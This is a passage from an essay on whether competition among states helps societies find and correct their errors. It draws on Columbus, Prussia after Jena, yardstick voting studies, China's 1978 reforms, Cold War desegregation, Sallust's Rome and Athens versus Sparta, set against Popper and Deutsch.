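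In the 1480s the king of Portugal rejected Christopher Columbus's plan to reach Asia by sailing west, so Columbus took it to Spain, whose rulers paid for it in 1492. The Portuguese experts were right about the plan, because Columbus had badly underestimated the distance to Asia and would have died at sea if America had not been in the way. People often cite his case to show the value of having many courts, but here competition among states gave a mistaken plan a second chance, and it succeeded because of a continent that none of the courts had considered.

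It is also unclear whether ending the Ming voyages was an error. They were very expensive and brought back little of practical value, so stopping them may have corrected an earlier mistake. A single ruler can make such a correction quickly. But because one court made the decision for everyone, nobody could find out whether a cheaper or more commercial fleet would have paid for itself.

The Ming ban on private overseas trade was more clearly an error. It drove merchants into smuggling and piracy, and the court took almost two centuries to lift even part of it, in 1567. The Ming had no strong rival next door, and the court changed course mainly because its own subjects were breaking the ban.

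### Prussia after Jena

In October 1806 Napoleon routed the Prussian army in one day, at Jena and Auerstedt. Prussia lost about half its territory in the peace treaty the following year. Its ministers then made more reforms in a few years than their predecessors had in decades. An edict of October 1807 ended hereditary serfdom from 1810 and let people choose their occupation regardless of birth. Towns gained elected councils in 1808, and the army opened officer posts to commoners. In 1812 the government gave Jews in Prussia's remaining territory most of the rights of citizens.

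The threat from France was the main cause, but the other channels contributed. French armies had shown that men with a stake in their country could fight well, which gave Prussians an alternative to their own system of flogging and forced service. Several leading reformers had also moved from other German states. The minister Karl vom Stein came from Nassau, and Gerhard von Scharnhorst, who rebuilt the army, had served Hanover. Some of the ideas were older than the defeat at Jena, and the crown had already begun to free peasants on its own estates. The defeat helped mainly by discrediting the people who had resisted reform.

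A rival that provokes a reform may then try to prevent it. Napoleon did not want Prussia to recover. In 1808 he limited its army to 42,000 men and forced the king to dismiss Stein, after French agents intercepted a letter in which Stein hoped for a German uprising.

Prussia also shows how much reform depended on the threat lasting. In May 1815, with Napoleon back in power in France, the king promised his subjects a constitution. Napoleon lost at Waterloo a month later, and Prussians did not get one until the revolution of 1848. The government did not extend the 1812 edict on Jews to most of the land it gained in 1815. Peasants became free, but rules issued in 1811 required many to surrender a third or a half of their land to their lords to own the rest. The reforms that made Prussia stronger lasted better than those that mainly benefited its subjects.

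### Divided regions that did not take off

If political division was useful, other divided regions should have done well too. But India and the Middle East, which Mokyr cites, did not industrialise first, and neither did Southeast Asia, which rarely had a dominant empire. Europe itself had been divided for more than a thousand years before its growth took off.

Supporters of the theory reply that only certain kinds of division help. Fernández-Villaverde and his co-authors note that their model gives Southeast Asia many tiny, fragile states and Europe several medium-sized ones. Koyama similarly argues that classical Greece grew for centuries and fifteenth-century Italy was richer per person than Britain would be until after 1800, but their city-states could not keep paying for defence against larger neighbours. Reason's reviewer adds that states need stable borders and governments, and some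 settled way of dealing with one another. Governments also have to be strong enough to protect innovators from local enemies but too weak to suppress the innovators themselves. In his view Europe met these conditions only after about 1650, which would explain the long delay.

These conditions are sensible, but people proposed them after seeing where growth happened. With enough conditions, only Europe will satisfy them all, and nobody can test the theory. Turchin criticizes explanations that rely on features unique to Europe for this reason. Koyama also wants historians to study India and the Middle East as closely as they have studied Europe and China.

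China's own periods of division are a better test, because its geography and much of its culture stayed the same. Turchin cites evidence that these periods were unusually inventive. The rival kingdoms of the Warring States period, which ended in 221 BC, rebuilt their governments and produced many of China's great schools of philosophy. Much later, gunpowder weapons developed quickly when China was divided and hardly at all when it was united. This supports the theory as it applies to technology, although historians may be more likely to notice inventions made in wartime.

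Competition among states can also end with one state conquering the rest, as Qin did at the end of the Warring States period. Its emperor is said to have burned the books of the philosophers its rivals had sheltered. In Europe, weaker states could usually find enough allies to stop the strongest. Fernández-Villaverde and his co-authors think that in China the northern plain made the strongest state so powerful that resistance was hopeless and its neighbours did better to submit.

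### Prosperous empires, and other causes

Empires could also govern well for long periods. Eighteenth-century China taxed its people lightly, its grain markets worked better than those in much of Europe, and its government tried to maintain public granaries against famine. Ko and his co-authors cite all this as evidence for the advantages of unity. A government may find it easier to prevent hunger if it isn't also paying for an arms race. Scheidel could reply that China's prosperity did not lead to sustained growth, but a government that fills its granaries has corrected an error in food policy even if such growth never follows.

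Other historians explain Europe's success differently. Jacobin's *The Roman Road to Capitalism and the Rise of the West* mentions the rise of capitalist farming and Europe's colonial expansion, and points out that regions influenced one another, which makes it hard to isolate a single cause. Kenneth Pomeranz argued that colonies gave Europe access to land and raw materials that it lacked at home. Scheidel answers that rivalry drove Europeans overseas. He thinks a united empire would have had little reason to spend so much on distant conquests.

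That answer may be right, but if competition among states deserves credit for the wealth from the colonies, it also deserves some of the blame for how Europeans obtained it. Slave ships took about 12.5 million people from Africa, and nearly two million of them died during the crossing. Conquest, forced labour and above all disease killed most of the native population of the Americas. None of these people had a vote in the competing states, and most had nowhere to escape to.

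Competition among states also led to wars that killed many Europeans. The Thirty Years' War, which ended in 1648, killed several million people in central Europe. In Scheidel's defence, unity did not always save lives. Koyama reports that war was more common in Europe than in China, but that the most devastating wars before modern times took place in China. A fair comparison would have to count deaths from the collapse of empires as well as from constant fighting between states. Even that count could not settle whether the gains justified the losses, since the people who gained were mostly not the people who suffered the losses.

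### What competition rewarded

Turchin explains the effect of interstate competition as selection. Rulers want absolute power, nobles want to avoid paying for the state, and ordinary people want to avoid taxes and military service. A state in which everyone gets their way cannot defend itself. Stronger neighbours destroy some of these states, and others survive by copying whatever seems to make their neighbours strong. Over time the survivors become better at getting people to cooperate, at least for war.

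Army sizes give some idea of the pressure on states. Most farming societies kept less than 1 per cent of their people under arms. Koyama estimates that England had about 0.45 per cent in 1600 and about 2 per cent in 1695. Prussia had 4 per cent in 1750, and Sweden reached 8.5 per cent in 1707, a level it could not sustain. But Venice and the Dutch Republic, despite their small populations, held out for centuries against much bigger states because trade had made them rich enough to pay for their defence. Competition could therefore reward a government for leaving its merchants alone.

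Turchin's example of a state that failed is Poland-Lithuania, which its neighbours divided among themselves between 1772 and 1795. A single member of its parliament could block any law, and foreign powers bribed members to do so. After losing territory in 1772, the Poles spent years planning reforms, and in May 1791 they adopted a constitution that abolished the veto. Russia invaded the following year to overturn it, and Russia and Prussia then took more of the country. After the final partition in 1795, there was no Polish state for 123 years. Poland's neighbours had good reason to keep its errors in place, because a Poland that corrected them would have been better able to defend its territory.

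Eliminating a state is a strange way to correct its errors. It may remove the state's bad institutions, but it also removes the good ones and leaves the people under a government they did not choose. A country that votes out its government, by contrast, still exists and can try something else. Other states may learn from an eliminated state's fate, but they will mostly learn how to avoid conquest.

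### Guns, taxes and tolls

Competition among states best corrected errors of method that weakened a state in war. After about 1450, European governments eagerly copied one another's cannon, fortresses and methods of drill, because a bad choice could make them lose a battle within a few years. The historian Tonio Andrade, whom Koyama cites, disputes that this made Europe unusual, since China was also often at war before 1683. But he agrees that competition between states drives military invention, so his evidence supports the general claim even if it weakens the contrast between Europe and China.

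Taxes are a harder case. European governments became much better at collecting them, which helped treasuries but not necessarily taxpayers. In the seventeenth century France spent more than three quarters of its revenue on the military in war years, and in the eighteenth Prussia spent about 80 per cent even in peacetime. In the story of the inflated harvest, military competition might well produce honest crop figures, because the army needs to know how much grain there is, but the army could then use those figures to take more grain.

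Traders sometimes benefited from competition among states. According to the Cato Institute's review, merchants could choose between routes through different territories, which pushed down tolls. But division also created more borders where tolls could be charged, while China had few internal tolls. Governments also copied bad policies from one another, such as trade barriers meant to keep a neighbour poor, which Hume spent much effort arguing against. A state that imitates a successful rival cannot easily tell which of the rival's policies caused its success.

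### When a wrong makes a state stronger

Competition among states does much worse at correcting errors of value, and sometimes makes them harder to correct. When British campaigners tried to abolish the slave trade in the late eighteenth century, their opponents argued that France would take over the business, so Britain would lose money and ships to its rivals without saving a single African. Every slave-trading state could make the same argument about the others.

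Japan's response to Western threats is another example. The government that took power in 1868 studied the strongest foreign states closely and copied their schools, factories and conscript armies. It also copied their imperialism, taking Taiwan in 1895 and annexing Korea in 1910.

Rivalry between states could help the victims of a wrong when helping them would hurt an enemy. In 1693 the king of Spain offered freedom to people who escaped from slavery in England's Carolina colony and became Catholics in Spanish Florida. Spain kept slaves itself, but its rivalry with England gave some people a refuge they would otherwise have been denied.

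The French abolition of slavery shows how unreliable competition among states was as a way of correcting errors. Enslaved people in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, rose in revolt in 1791. Two years later, when France was at war with Britain and Spain, French officials there declared them free, partly to win them over as soldiers. The government in Paris extended abolition to all its colonies in 1794. France made peace with Britain in March 1802, and in May Napoleon's government passed a law that kept slavery in the colonies Britain was returning. His troops restored slavery in Guadeloupe but failed in Saint-Domingue because the people they were trying to re-enslave had their own army.

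British campaigners eventually learned to use the war too. In 1806 they persuaded Parliament to stop British ships from supplying slaves to enemy colonies, by arguing that this would damage France and its allies. Parliament banned the British slave trade as a whole in 1807, after a long campaign of petitions and boycotts at home had changed many people's minds about the trade itself. Britain then spent decades using treaties, payments and naval patrols to press other countries to give up the trade. It could do this largely because its navy had no serious rival left.

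## Can a society see its errors without a foreign comparison?

Before anyone could petition Parliament against the slave trade, someone had to notice that it was wrong, at a time when most Europeans took it for granted. The two traditions first disagree about how people come to notice such errors. Deutsch thinks people who are free to criticise can find any error by thinking and arguing. Writers who follow Hume doubt that people who all grew up with the same custom will question it until they meet someone who lives without it. A reader of A Thousand Nations asked how people with no outside comparison would know that their leader was bad.

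### Greeks, Ethiopians and horses

Popper accepted much of this view. In *The Myth of the Framework*, an essay in a 1994 collection of the same name, he argued that Western civilisation came largely from culture clash, and retold a story from the Greek historian Herodotus. King Darius of Persia asked some Greeks, who burned their dead, what payment would persuade them to eat their fathers' bodies. They said that nothing would. He then asked a people who did eat their dead what payment would persuade them to burn the bodies instead, and they begged him not to mention anything so horrible. Neither side persuaded the other, but Popper thought the meeting was still fruitful, at least for Herodotus, who concluded that we should respect customs unlike our own.

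Popper's best example of why culture clash matters was Xenophanes, a wandering Greek poet of the sixth century BC. Xenophanes noticed that Ethiopians gave their gods flat noses and black skin, while Thracians gave theirs blue eyes and red hair. He added that horses would draw gods like horses if they could draw. Comparing these pictures gave him a reason to doubt all of them, including the Greek one, though it could not show which was right. He concluded that human knowledge is guesswork. Popper admitted in a footnote that he had not fully understood the importance of culture clash when he wrote *The Open Society*.

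In a speech in Barcelona, *On a Little-Known Chapter of Mediterranean History* (1989), Popper called culture clash an "undoubtedly true" but "quite insufficient" explanation of Athens's achievements. He thought the Athenian book market was also part of the explanation. Peisistratus, who ruled Athens as a tyrant in the sixth century BC, had someone write down Homer's poems, and Popper guessed that he also had copies distributed. Athenians learned to read from Homer, and by 399 BC they could buy old works of philosophy cheaply. Their democracy also relied on reading and writing. To banish a politician who seemed dangerously powerful, citizens scratched his name on a piece of broken pottery.

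Popper offered the book market as a conjecture, and the dates suggest that it can explain only part of the rise of Greek criticism. Thales and Anaximander, the first Greek philosophers, worked in Miletus, across the Aegean from Athens, probably before Athens had a book market. Books may therefore explain how criticism spread among ordinary citizens better than they explain how it began. Contact with foreigners was not enough to produce criticism either. The Phoenicians traded all over the Mediterranean and left no comparable body of criticism, though little of what they wrote survives.

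The same essay also contains a good example for Deutsch's side. Thales taught that the earth floats on water like a ship. Popper conjectured that Anaximander asked what held up the water, and what held that up in turn. Anaximander proposed instead that nothing supports the earth, and that it stays in place because it is equally far from everything else. On this account, he saw the problem by noticing that the water needed a support just as the earth did, and he didn't need a foreigner to point it out.

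People can find an error that everyone around them shares if the mistaken belief has a flaw in its own logic. A cruel custom may have no such flaw, and even people who are free to question it have to think of doing so.

### Voters who look over the state line

Voters usually know what they pay in tax but not what public services ought to cost. Besley and Case (1992), in *Incumbent Behavior*, modelled how comparison with a neighbouring state can help them. In their model, a good governor taxes only what services cost, while a bad one takes extra for himself. Costs also rise for reasons voters cannot see, so they cannot tell from a tax rise alone whether the governor is bad or services became more expensive. If the neighbouring state had the same increase in costs but a smaller tax rise, the governor can no longer blame costs for the difference.

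Let p be the chance that a governor is good, and q the chance that costs are low enough for a bad governor's tax to look acceptable. Without a comparison, the chance that voters re-elect a bad governor is (1 − p)q. If costs always move together in the two states and voters compare them, it falls to (1 − p)²q, because a bad governor survives only if the neighbouring governor is bad too. With p at 0.6 and q at 0.5, the chance falls from 20 to 8 per cent. In the remaining 8 per cent, the two states share the error, and voters in neither see anything unusual because both governors overcharge by the same amount.

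Besley and Case tested whether voters judge their governor by comparison with neighbouring states, using data from the 48 mainland American states. In 85 elections between 1979 and 1988, governors who had raised income tax were more likely to lose or retire, but less so if neighbouring states had raised theirs too. On these estimates, if a governor with a 30 per cent chance of losing office raises a fairly well-off couple's tax by $100, that chance rises to about 54 per cent, or to about 35 per cent if the neighbours do the same. In a longer series starting in 1962, the estimated neighbour effect is similar in size but so imprecise that it could easily be due to chance.

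Another explanation, which Besley and Case credit to the economist Richard Zeckhauser, is that voters may already have a sense of what tax rise is reasonable in a bad year, and neighbours' taxes may just track it. If so, voters would not need the comparison. Johnson (2014), in *Yardstick Competition*, looked for a clearer sign of comparison in counties that receive a neighbouring state's television, such as those in eastern Arkansas where some people watch Tennessee stations. If voters compare governors, Tennessee's taxes should affect how these people vote in Arkansas. Using elections from 1960 to 2000, Johnson found very little evidence of this, except for income tax when both governors were Democrats.

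The evidence is better for cigarette taxes. Esteller-Moré and Rizzo found in *US Excise Tax Horizontal Interdependence* that, between 1992 and 2006, a one-cent rise in a neighbouring state's cigarette tax was associated with a 0.18-cent rise at home. Only states whose governors could run again responded, which suggests that governors were thinking about voters. Neighbouring states' petrol taxes also moved together, but apparently because governors feared losing sales across the border.

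These comparisons are all within one country, so a state without rivals could keep whatever benefit they bring by letting its regions set their own taxes.

### Governments that watch one another grow

Governments may also learn from independent countries. Buera, Monge-Naranjo and Primiceri (2010), in *Learning the Wealth of Nations*, studied 133 countries from 1950 to 2001 and classed each one's policies every year as either market-oriented or interventionist. In their model, a government starts with beliefs about how fast its economy would grow under each approach. It revises them each year in the light of growth at home and abroad, giving more weight to nearby countries. It chooses markets if

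E(growth under markets) − E(growth under intervention) > K

E stands for what the government expects, and K is the political cost of market policies. In the model's estimates, K is higher in poorer and less democratic countries and during civil wars.

Governments switched policy only 101 times in the data, so predicting the switches is a hard test. The learning model got 77.4 per cent of them right to within three years, but only 24.7 per cent when Buera and his co-authors froze beliefs at their 1950 level. A version with a worldwide trend and no learning got 69.9 per cent, so learning adds less once the model allows for the trend. But with data up to 1990, the trend-only version predicted that the share of market-oriented countries would rise by 5.6 percentage points by 2001, while the learning model predicted 17.7. The actual rise was 24.2.

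This is decent evidence that governments learn, but the headline figures combine learning from their own slumps with learning from their neighbours. The model also leaves out pressure from foreign lenders, who sometimes insisted on market reforms. *Learning, policy making, and market reforms*, a book on privatisation and trade policy, likewise concludes that governments on average learned from others' experience. One simulation comes closest to a world without foreign comparison, because its governments think other countries' results hardly apply to them. Most countries in it keep interventionist policies even longer than they really did.

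Comparison also misled some governments, judging by the model's later estimates. In the 1950s interventionist economies grew faster than market-oriented ones, which strengthened the case for intervention. Market economies later did well, but mostly where people had expected them to, so governments elsewhere could doubt that the same policies would work for them. In the model, the typical country would have switched to market-oriented policies in the 1960s instead of around 1991 if governments had assumed that policies work the same way everywhere.

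### What Chinese leaders saw in 1978

In May 1978, Chinese vice-premier Gu Mu took more than twenty officials on a five-week tour of France, Switzerland, Belgium, Denmark and West Germany. Batson (2019), in *A European inspiration for Chinese decentralization*, writes that this was when they first saw for themselves how advanced Western technology was and how well people lived. The delegation reported that one West German mine produced 50 million tonnes of brown coal a year with 2,000 workers, and estimated that China would need 160,000 to produce as much. According to *News from another planet* (2024), an opinion piece in Table.Media, the findings deeply shocked China's political elite.

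Deng Xiaoping, who was becoming China's most powerful leader, needed less persuading. He had lived in France in the 1920s. According to the Wilson Center's *Seeking Truth from Facts*, he could compare the country with his memories when he returned on an official visit in 1975. In October 1978 he toured a Nissan factory in Japan. When his hosts told him it made 94 cars a year per worker, he replied that this was 93 more than China's best car plant made per worker.

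These visits did not start the reforms. Mao had died in 1976, and his successors arrested his most radical allies a month later. Deng had written much of the new programme in 1975, and it contributed to his fall from power. The historian Ezra Vogel, quoted by Camphor Press, places the key debates at a 34-day party conference late in 1978. Many officials there had suffered under Mao and did not need to see Europe to know that his policies had failed. The visits showed them how far behind China was, and that foreign governments were willing to lend and sell to it. They also provided a few models. Officials who went to Hong Kong and Macau that spring suggested turning two nearby border areas into export bases, which became the special economic zones of Shenzhen and Zhuhai.

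Visitors who saw a modern steelworks abroad learned that China's were backward, but buying one could not fix the causes. China's leaders at first drew too simple a conclusion and ordered far more foreign machinery than the country could afford. By late 1979, according to Time's *China from Peking to Paris*, Beijing had cancelled or postponed orders worth billions of dollars.

The most important early reform owed little to foreign travel, because the useful comparison was between Chinese villages. Peasants in Anhui province had tried a form of household farming after the famine, until Mao stopped it. Late in 1978 farmers in the Anhui village of Xiaogang secretly divided their collective land among households. Harvests rose, sympathetic provincial leaders protected the farmers, and within about five years nearly all of rural China had adopted household farming.

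People in China had known for years that collective farming worked badly, but it had been dangerous to say so. The fear persisted after Mao's death. In a British file, *Visits of Foreign and Commonwealth officials to Hong Kong 1978*, a visitor describes Chinese factories full of idle machines, where managers were wary of carrying out the new policies too quickly in case the party changed direction again.

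China's leaders could also choose which comparisons to act on. Gu's delegation toured five democracies, but the party did not copy their elections. In December 1978 an electrician named Wei Jingsheng put up a poster in Beijing arguing that China needed democracy as well as modern industry. The police arrested him the following March, and a court sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

### People with no vote

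The Athenian statesman Solon cancelled the debts of poor citizens around 600 BC and forbade anyone to enslave an Athenian for debt. Popper admired this as the first constitution designed to protect citizens' freedom, but acknowledged that it overlooked the foreign slaves whom Athenians bought. He said the American revolution had the same limitation. He also mentioned that literate slaves, writing from dictation, produced the books sold in the Athenian market. Athenians could buy new works of philosophy there, but few seem to have found the book trade's dependence on slavery worth criticising.

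The slaves had no votes, and the neighbouring cities kept slaves too. But a Greek city sometimes freed an enemy's captives for its own reasons, as Spain later did in Florida. After Thebes defeated Sparta in 371 BC, the Theban general Epaminondas freed the Messenians, whom the Spartans had used as forced farm labour for some three centuries. The orator Alcidamas defended the Messenians by saying that nature had made nobody a slave. The Thebans kept their own slaves, although his argument applied equally to those slaves.

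Colonial subjects were in a similar position. In 1884 and 1885 European governments met in Berlin to agree on rules for claiming territory in Africa, and no African government took part. King Leopold II of Belgium gained the Congo, where his agents forced villagers to collect rubber. E. D. Morel, a clerk at a British shipping firm, worked out what was happening from trade records. Ships were bringing rubber and ivory to Antwerp and taking back mostly guns and ammunition, so nobody could have been paying the Congolese for their work. His campaign and a British consul's report in 1904 pressured Belgium into taking the colony from the king in 1908. However, France ran a similar rubber system just across the Congo river, and Britain, which wanted France as an ally, complained much less about it.

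Foreigners harmed by a policy may at least have a government to speak for them. The Chinese government objected to British merchants smuggling opium into China, and when Britain went to war over the dispute, the House of Commons debated whether this was right. The British government survived by 271 votes to 262 in April 1840. Many members of Parliament could see the wrong, and the Chinese government had made its complaint clear. But China was too weak to force Britain to act on the complaint, and the Chinese could not vote in British elections.

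Other states therefore represented people who could not vote only occasionally, usually when it served those states' own interests. Some victims, such as people not yet born, have no state to represent them.

### What a sole power could use instead

A sole power would have no foreign countries to learn from, but it could still compare its own regions. This can expose errors of method, and also some errors of value if a region has already stopped doing the wrong thing. Wyoming gave women the vote in 1869, when it was still a territory, and by the end of 1914 women could vote on equal terms in eleven states. Opponents elsewhere found it harder to argue that women's suffrage would ruin family life, since anyone could visit Wyoming and check. This comparison would not have worked if every region had kept women from voting, or if the central government had imposed one rule everywhere.

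Historical records can help even when every living community agrees. In his Barcelona speech, Popper described how Renaissance scholars recovered the work of ancient Greeks, including Aristarchus, who thought the earth moved round the sun. This was a kind of culture clash with people who had died well over a thousand years earlier. History also supports Williams's suspicion that our own society is committing some grave wrong. But we can't use it to identify which of our customs is the mistake if earlier societies had the same one, and it is little help with new problems. The record is also biased towards people who could write, so we know much more about what slaveholders thought than about what their slaves thought.

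Dissenting communities can reveal a wrong that the majority has never questioned. In 1688 four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote the first known protest against slavery in the English colonies. They asked their fellow Quakers whether they would like to be slaves, an argument that needed no foreign example. But the writers came from Germany and the Netherlands, and they also warned that Europeans would be shocked to hear that Quakers treated people like cattle, so their protest owed something to culture clash too. The local Quaker meetings passed it up to the yearly meeting, which set it aside, and Philadelphia's Quakers did not ban slaveholding among their members until 1776. A sole power that tolerated dissenters would have people like these, but it could ignore them for just as long. It would also have many dissenters who were wrong, and no easy way to tell which ones were right.

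Deliberate trials, in the spirit of Popper's piecemeal engineering, are the best substitute for foreign comparison when the error is one of method. Buera and colleagues assume that governments do not experiment on purpose, partly because they can watch other countries instead. A sole power would have no other countries to watch, so it would have more reason to run its own trials. Mexico ran one in 1997, when it began paying poor families to keep their children in school. It chose 320 of 506 villages at random to receive the money first, and enrolment rose in those villages compared with the rest. The programme continued and grew after the ruling party lost power in 2000. A trial like this can be better evidence than a foreign example because, apart from the payments, the two groups of villages differ only by chance. AI simulations might one day make such tests cheaper.

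Trials are much worse at revealing errors of value, since they measure only what the people running them think is important. From 1932 the US Public Health Service followed about 400 Black men with syphilis in Alabama, most of whom could not vote, to see what the disease did untreated. The doctors kept withholding treatment after penicillin became standard in the 1940s, and published their results in medical journals for decades. They recorded the men's deaths carefully, but took them as findings about syphilis. The study ended in 1972, after a former employee, Peter Buxtun, gave the story to a journalist. Buxtun's family had fled Czechoslovakia when he was a baby, and he had compared the study to the experiments of Nazi doctors when he first objected to it.

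## Do rivals keep an open society open, or close it?

Rival states can protect a society's means of correcting its errors, but they can also give its rulers a reason to shut those means down. Suppose the state in the harvest story has a hostile neighbour. If a clerk publishes the true grain figures, the generals may listen to him because they worry about hungry conscripts. Or the rulers may imprison him because he has told the enemy how weak the country is.

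### Rome without Carthage

The Roman historian Sallust, who wrote around 40 BC during the civil wars, thought his republic had needed an enemy. He argued that fear of enemies had kept the senate and the common people moderate toward each other until Rome destroyed Carthage, its great North African rival, in 146 BC, and that once the fear had gone, both sides took whatever they could. In 133 BC a group of senators and their followers clubbed to death Tiberius Gracchus, an elected tribune who was giving public land to poor citizens. Just over a century later, one man ruled Rome. An essay in War on the Rocks describes how Sallust's argument shaped later thinking about great-power rivalry.

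There are good reasons to doubt that the lack of an enemy caused Rome's conflict over land. Carthage had lost its empire and nearly all its fleet by 201 BC, so it had posed little danger for half a century before Rome destroyed it. The Romans also had new enemies to fear afterwards. Between 113 and 105 BC the Cimbri and their allies, migrating peoples from the north, crushed several Roman armies. Alarmed voters elected the general Marius consul five years in a row, against the usual rules, which set a bad precedent for later generals. Conquest had also brought Rome enormous wealth and many slaves, which may better explain the conflict.

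Sallust himself seems to have had doubts. Kapust (2011) points out that in the *Histories*, a later work, Sallust dated the class struggle to Rome's early days, when the city had plenty of enemies. Roman tradition said that in 494 BC, with war threatening, the common people left the city and refused to fight until they got tribunes to protect them. The historians who recorded this wrote centuries later and may have invented much of it. But if the story is roughly true, foreign enemies helped the common people mainly by giving them bargaining power, rather than by creating harmony.

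### Segregation and the Cold War

The evidence is much better for the United States after 1945. In December 1952, as Senator Joseph McCarthy prepared to take over the committee he would use to hunt for communists, the Justice Department filed a brief supporting the Black families who had sued in *Brown v. Board of Education*. The Supreme Court ruled in that case in 1954 that segregated public schools were unconstitutional. The department argued, among other things, that racial discrimination provided "grist for the Communist propaganda mills".

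*Desegregation as a Cold War Imperative* (Dudziak, 1988) uses State Department records to show that officials had worried for years about the harm racial discrimination did to foreign relations. Newspapers in Asia and Africa reported lynchings and segregation, and Soviet diplomats raised them at the United Nations. Restaurants and hotels in Washington turned away dark-skinned foreign officials, mistaking them for Black Americans, and served them once they proved they were foreign. The Justice Department began supporting civil rights plaintiffs in 1948, in a case about house sales, and quoted a letter on foreign relations by Dean Acheson of the State Department. For *Brown*, Acheson, by then secretary of state, wrote that the damage had grown steadily worse over the previous six years. Within an hour of the ruling, the government's radio station, Voice of America, broadcast the news to eastern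 Europe.

Dudziak's evidence shows that a foreign rival gave the government a reason to side with people whose complaints it had mostly ignored. This is an example of competition among states helping to correct an error of value, which the threat of war rarely does. She does not claim that the Cold War decided the case. The justices did not mention it in their opinion, and she accepts that President Truman also had moral reasons and wanted Black votes. Black lawyers and families had been bringing such cases long before American diplomats took an interest.

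However, a government that wants foreigners to think well of it can either reform or hide its faults, and the United States did both. The State Department paid for Black speakers to tell African audiences that conditions were improving. It also took away the passport of Paul Robeson, a Black singer who praised the Soviet Union and condemned American racism, and did not return it until 1958. The reform was at first mostly symbolic. Ten years after *Brown*, only about 1 per cent of Black children in the former Confederate states went to school with white children. The government could still easily broadcast the ruling abroad, where few people could check the enrolment figures.

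Anticommunism also helped segregationists. Governor Herman Talmadge of Georgia argued that Americans were changing their laws to please *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper. Others called integration a communist idea. The rivalry therefore helped Black campaigners who declared their loyalty, but made life harder for those with left-wing sympathies.

### Soldiers who want a vote

Governments that fight with mass armies need many ordinary people to fight willingly. In 1954 the sociologist Stanislav Andreski proposed that societies become more equal when a larger share of the population serves in the military. The economists Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni developed a more precise version in 2008. In their model, conscripts fight hard only if they expect a share of the country's wealth afterwards. A ruling elite can promise to share it, but may break the promise once the war is over. Giving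 soldiers the vote makes the promise believable, because they can then vote for the benefits themselves.

Surprisingly, the model implies that a moderate threat is best for democracy. If the threat is slight, the elite has no reason to concede anything. If it is extreme and lasting, the elite will always need its soldiers, so the soldiers can believe its promises even without the vote.

Britain in 1918 seems to fit the idea that war widens the vote. After more than three years of war and two of conscription, Parliament gave the vote to almost all men over 21 and to many women over 30, which raised the electorate from about 8 million to 21 million. Men who had served could vote at 19, while conscientious objectors lost the vote for five years. But many of the women who had worked in munitions factories were under 30 and still could not vote. Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden, which had stayed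 out of the war, also gave women the vote between 1915 and 1921. Fear of revolution and decades of campaigning probably mattered in all these countries, so war may have affected the timing more than the result.

A right won in war can also be lost. Lieberman (2025) recounts how some 180,000 Black soldiers fought for the Union in the American Civil War, and how the Fifteenth Amendment then banned racial restrictions on voting. But the federal government no longer needed those soldiers, and by 1877 it had stopped using troops to protect Black voters. Southern states used literacy tests and poll taxes to stop Black citizens from voting.

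### Waves that follow the winner

Seva Gunitsky, a political scientist, argues that struggles among great powers affect domestic politics almost everywhere. In *Aftershocks* (2017) he studies four sudden shifts of power in the twentieth century: the two world wars, the Great Depression and the Soviet collapse. Each shift changed other countries in three ways. The rising power could impose its own system by force, as the Soviet Union did in eastern Europe after 1945. It could offer money and trade, as the United States did in western Europe. Some countries also copied the rising power without pressure, because its success made its system look good.

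Shifts in power among rival states have also helped fascism and communism spread. Germany's recovery from the Depression made fascism attractive in the 1930s, and Soviet victory spread communism in the 1940s. In *From Shocks to Waves* (2014), Gunitsky uses statistical tests to show that changes in the great powers' shares of power help explain the waves of democracy, fascism and communism, even after allowing for conditions inside each country and influence between neighbours. When he measures power by GDP instead of military and industrial resources, the link with democracy remains statistically significant in five of six versions of the model.

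The Soviet case is awkward for Gunitsky's argument. In a roundtable on his book (Hyde, Edelstein and colleagues, 2019, *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 22*), Kyle Lascurettes notes that on Gunitsky's own measure of power the Soviet Union was ahead of the United States in the mid-1980s. It lost most of its power between 1990 and 1992, after communist governments in eastern Europe had begun to fall, so their fall may have caused the loss. Gunitsky accepts that Soviet reforms set off the collapse, but replies that its effects on other countries still followed the usual pattern.

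Many countries also became democracies before they were ready. The Page 99 Test (2017) quotes Gunitsky's explanation of the wave of democratisation after the First World War, when absolute monarchy looked finished and communism was struggling to survive in Russia. By 1938 most of the new democracies in central and eastern Europe had become dictatorships. Gunitsky compares such waves to stock market bubbles because the pressure to democratise is strong but brief, and local problems return once it passes.

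His evidence is more about the effects of who wins a rivalry than about whether rivalry itself is good for open societies. A democratic victory spreads elections for a while, and an autocratic victory would presumably do the opposite. An open society that relies on rivals to correct its errors also risks losing to one of them.

### Athens and Sparta

Popper and Deutsch both treated Sparta as the classic closed society and Athens as its opposite. In *The Open Society*, Popper listed the aims of Spartan policy as keeping out foreign influence and egalitarian ideas, avoiding dependence on trade, and dominating its neighbours without growing too large. Centuries of rivalry with those neighbours did not make Sparta more open. Sparta feared the helots, its forced farm labourers, who greatly outnumbered its citizens. The historian Thucydides reports that the Spartans once offered freedom to the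 helots who had fought best for them, then secretly killed the roughly 2,000 who came forward, because they seemed the most likely to rebel.

Deutsch describes Athens as an early enlightenment that did not last, and thinks defeat by Sparta helped to end it. Athens had already voted to close its society before that defeat, because it was losing the war. In 413 BC it lost a huge expedition in Sicily, and soon it was running out of money. Politicians told the assembly that the king of Persia would pay for the war if Athens became less democratic. In 411, after a series of political murders, frightened citizens voted to hand power to a council of four hundred, but the Persian money never came.

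The war also helped to reopen Athens. Poor citizens rowed many of the warships, and the fleet, then at Samos, refused to obey the new government. The oligarchs could not defend the city without those rowers, and within about a year it had its full democracy back. A critic of democracy from the same century had admitted that the poor deserved their power because they rowed the ships.

Sandall (2008) complains that Popper never clearly explained how an open society should defend itself. This is a little harsh, since Popper wanted international institutions to stop aggression. But Athens had no such institutions when it faced Sparta in 411 BC.

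### The garrison state

In 1941 the American political scientist Harold Lasswell warned that permanent danger might turn even democracies into what he called garrison states, run by "specialists on violence". Bombers had put civilians in as much danger as soldiers, so he expected whole populations to accept military discipline. Governments would replace real elections with staged votes of approval and make work compulsory. The new rulers would have to keep people afraid of war, since their power depended on that fear. Lasswell presented this as a possibility to guard against, not a firm forecast.

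The United States did not become a garrison state in four decades of Cold War. Military spending fell from about 14 per cent of GDP in 1953 to under 5 per cent in the late 1970s. Congress refused to make military training universal and let the draft end in 1973. The political scientist Aaron Friedberg gives much of the credit to Americans' old distrust of central government. If he is right, the country stayed open under threat because of the kind of tradition that Popper's definition of democracy requires.

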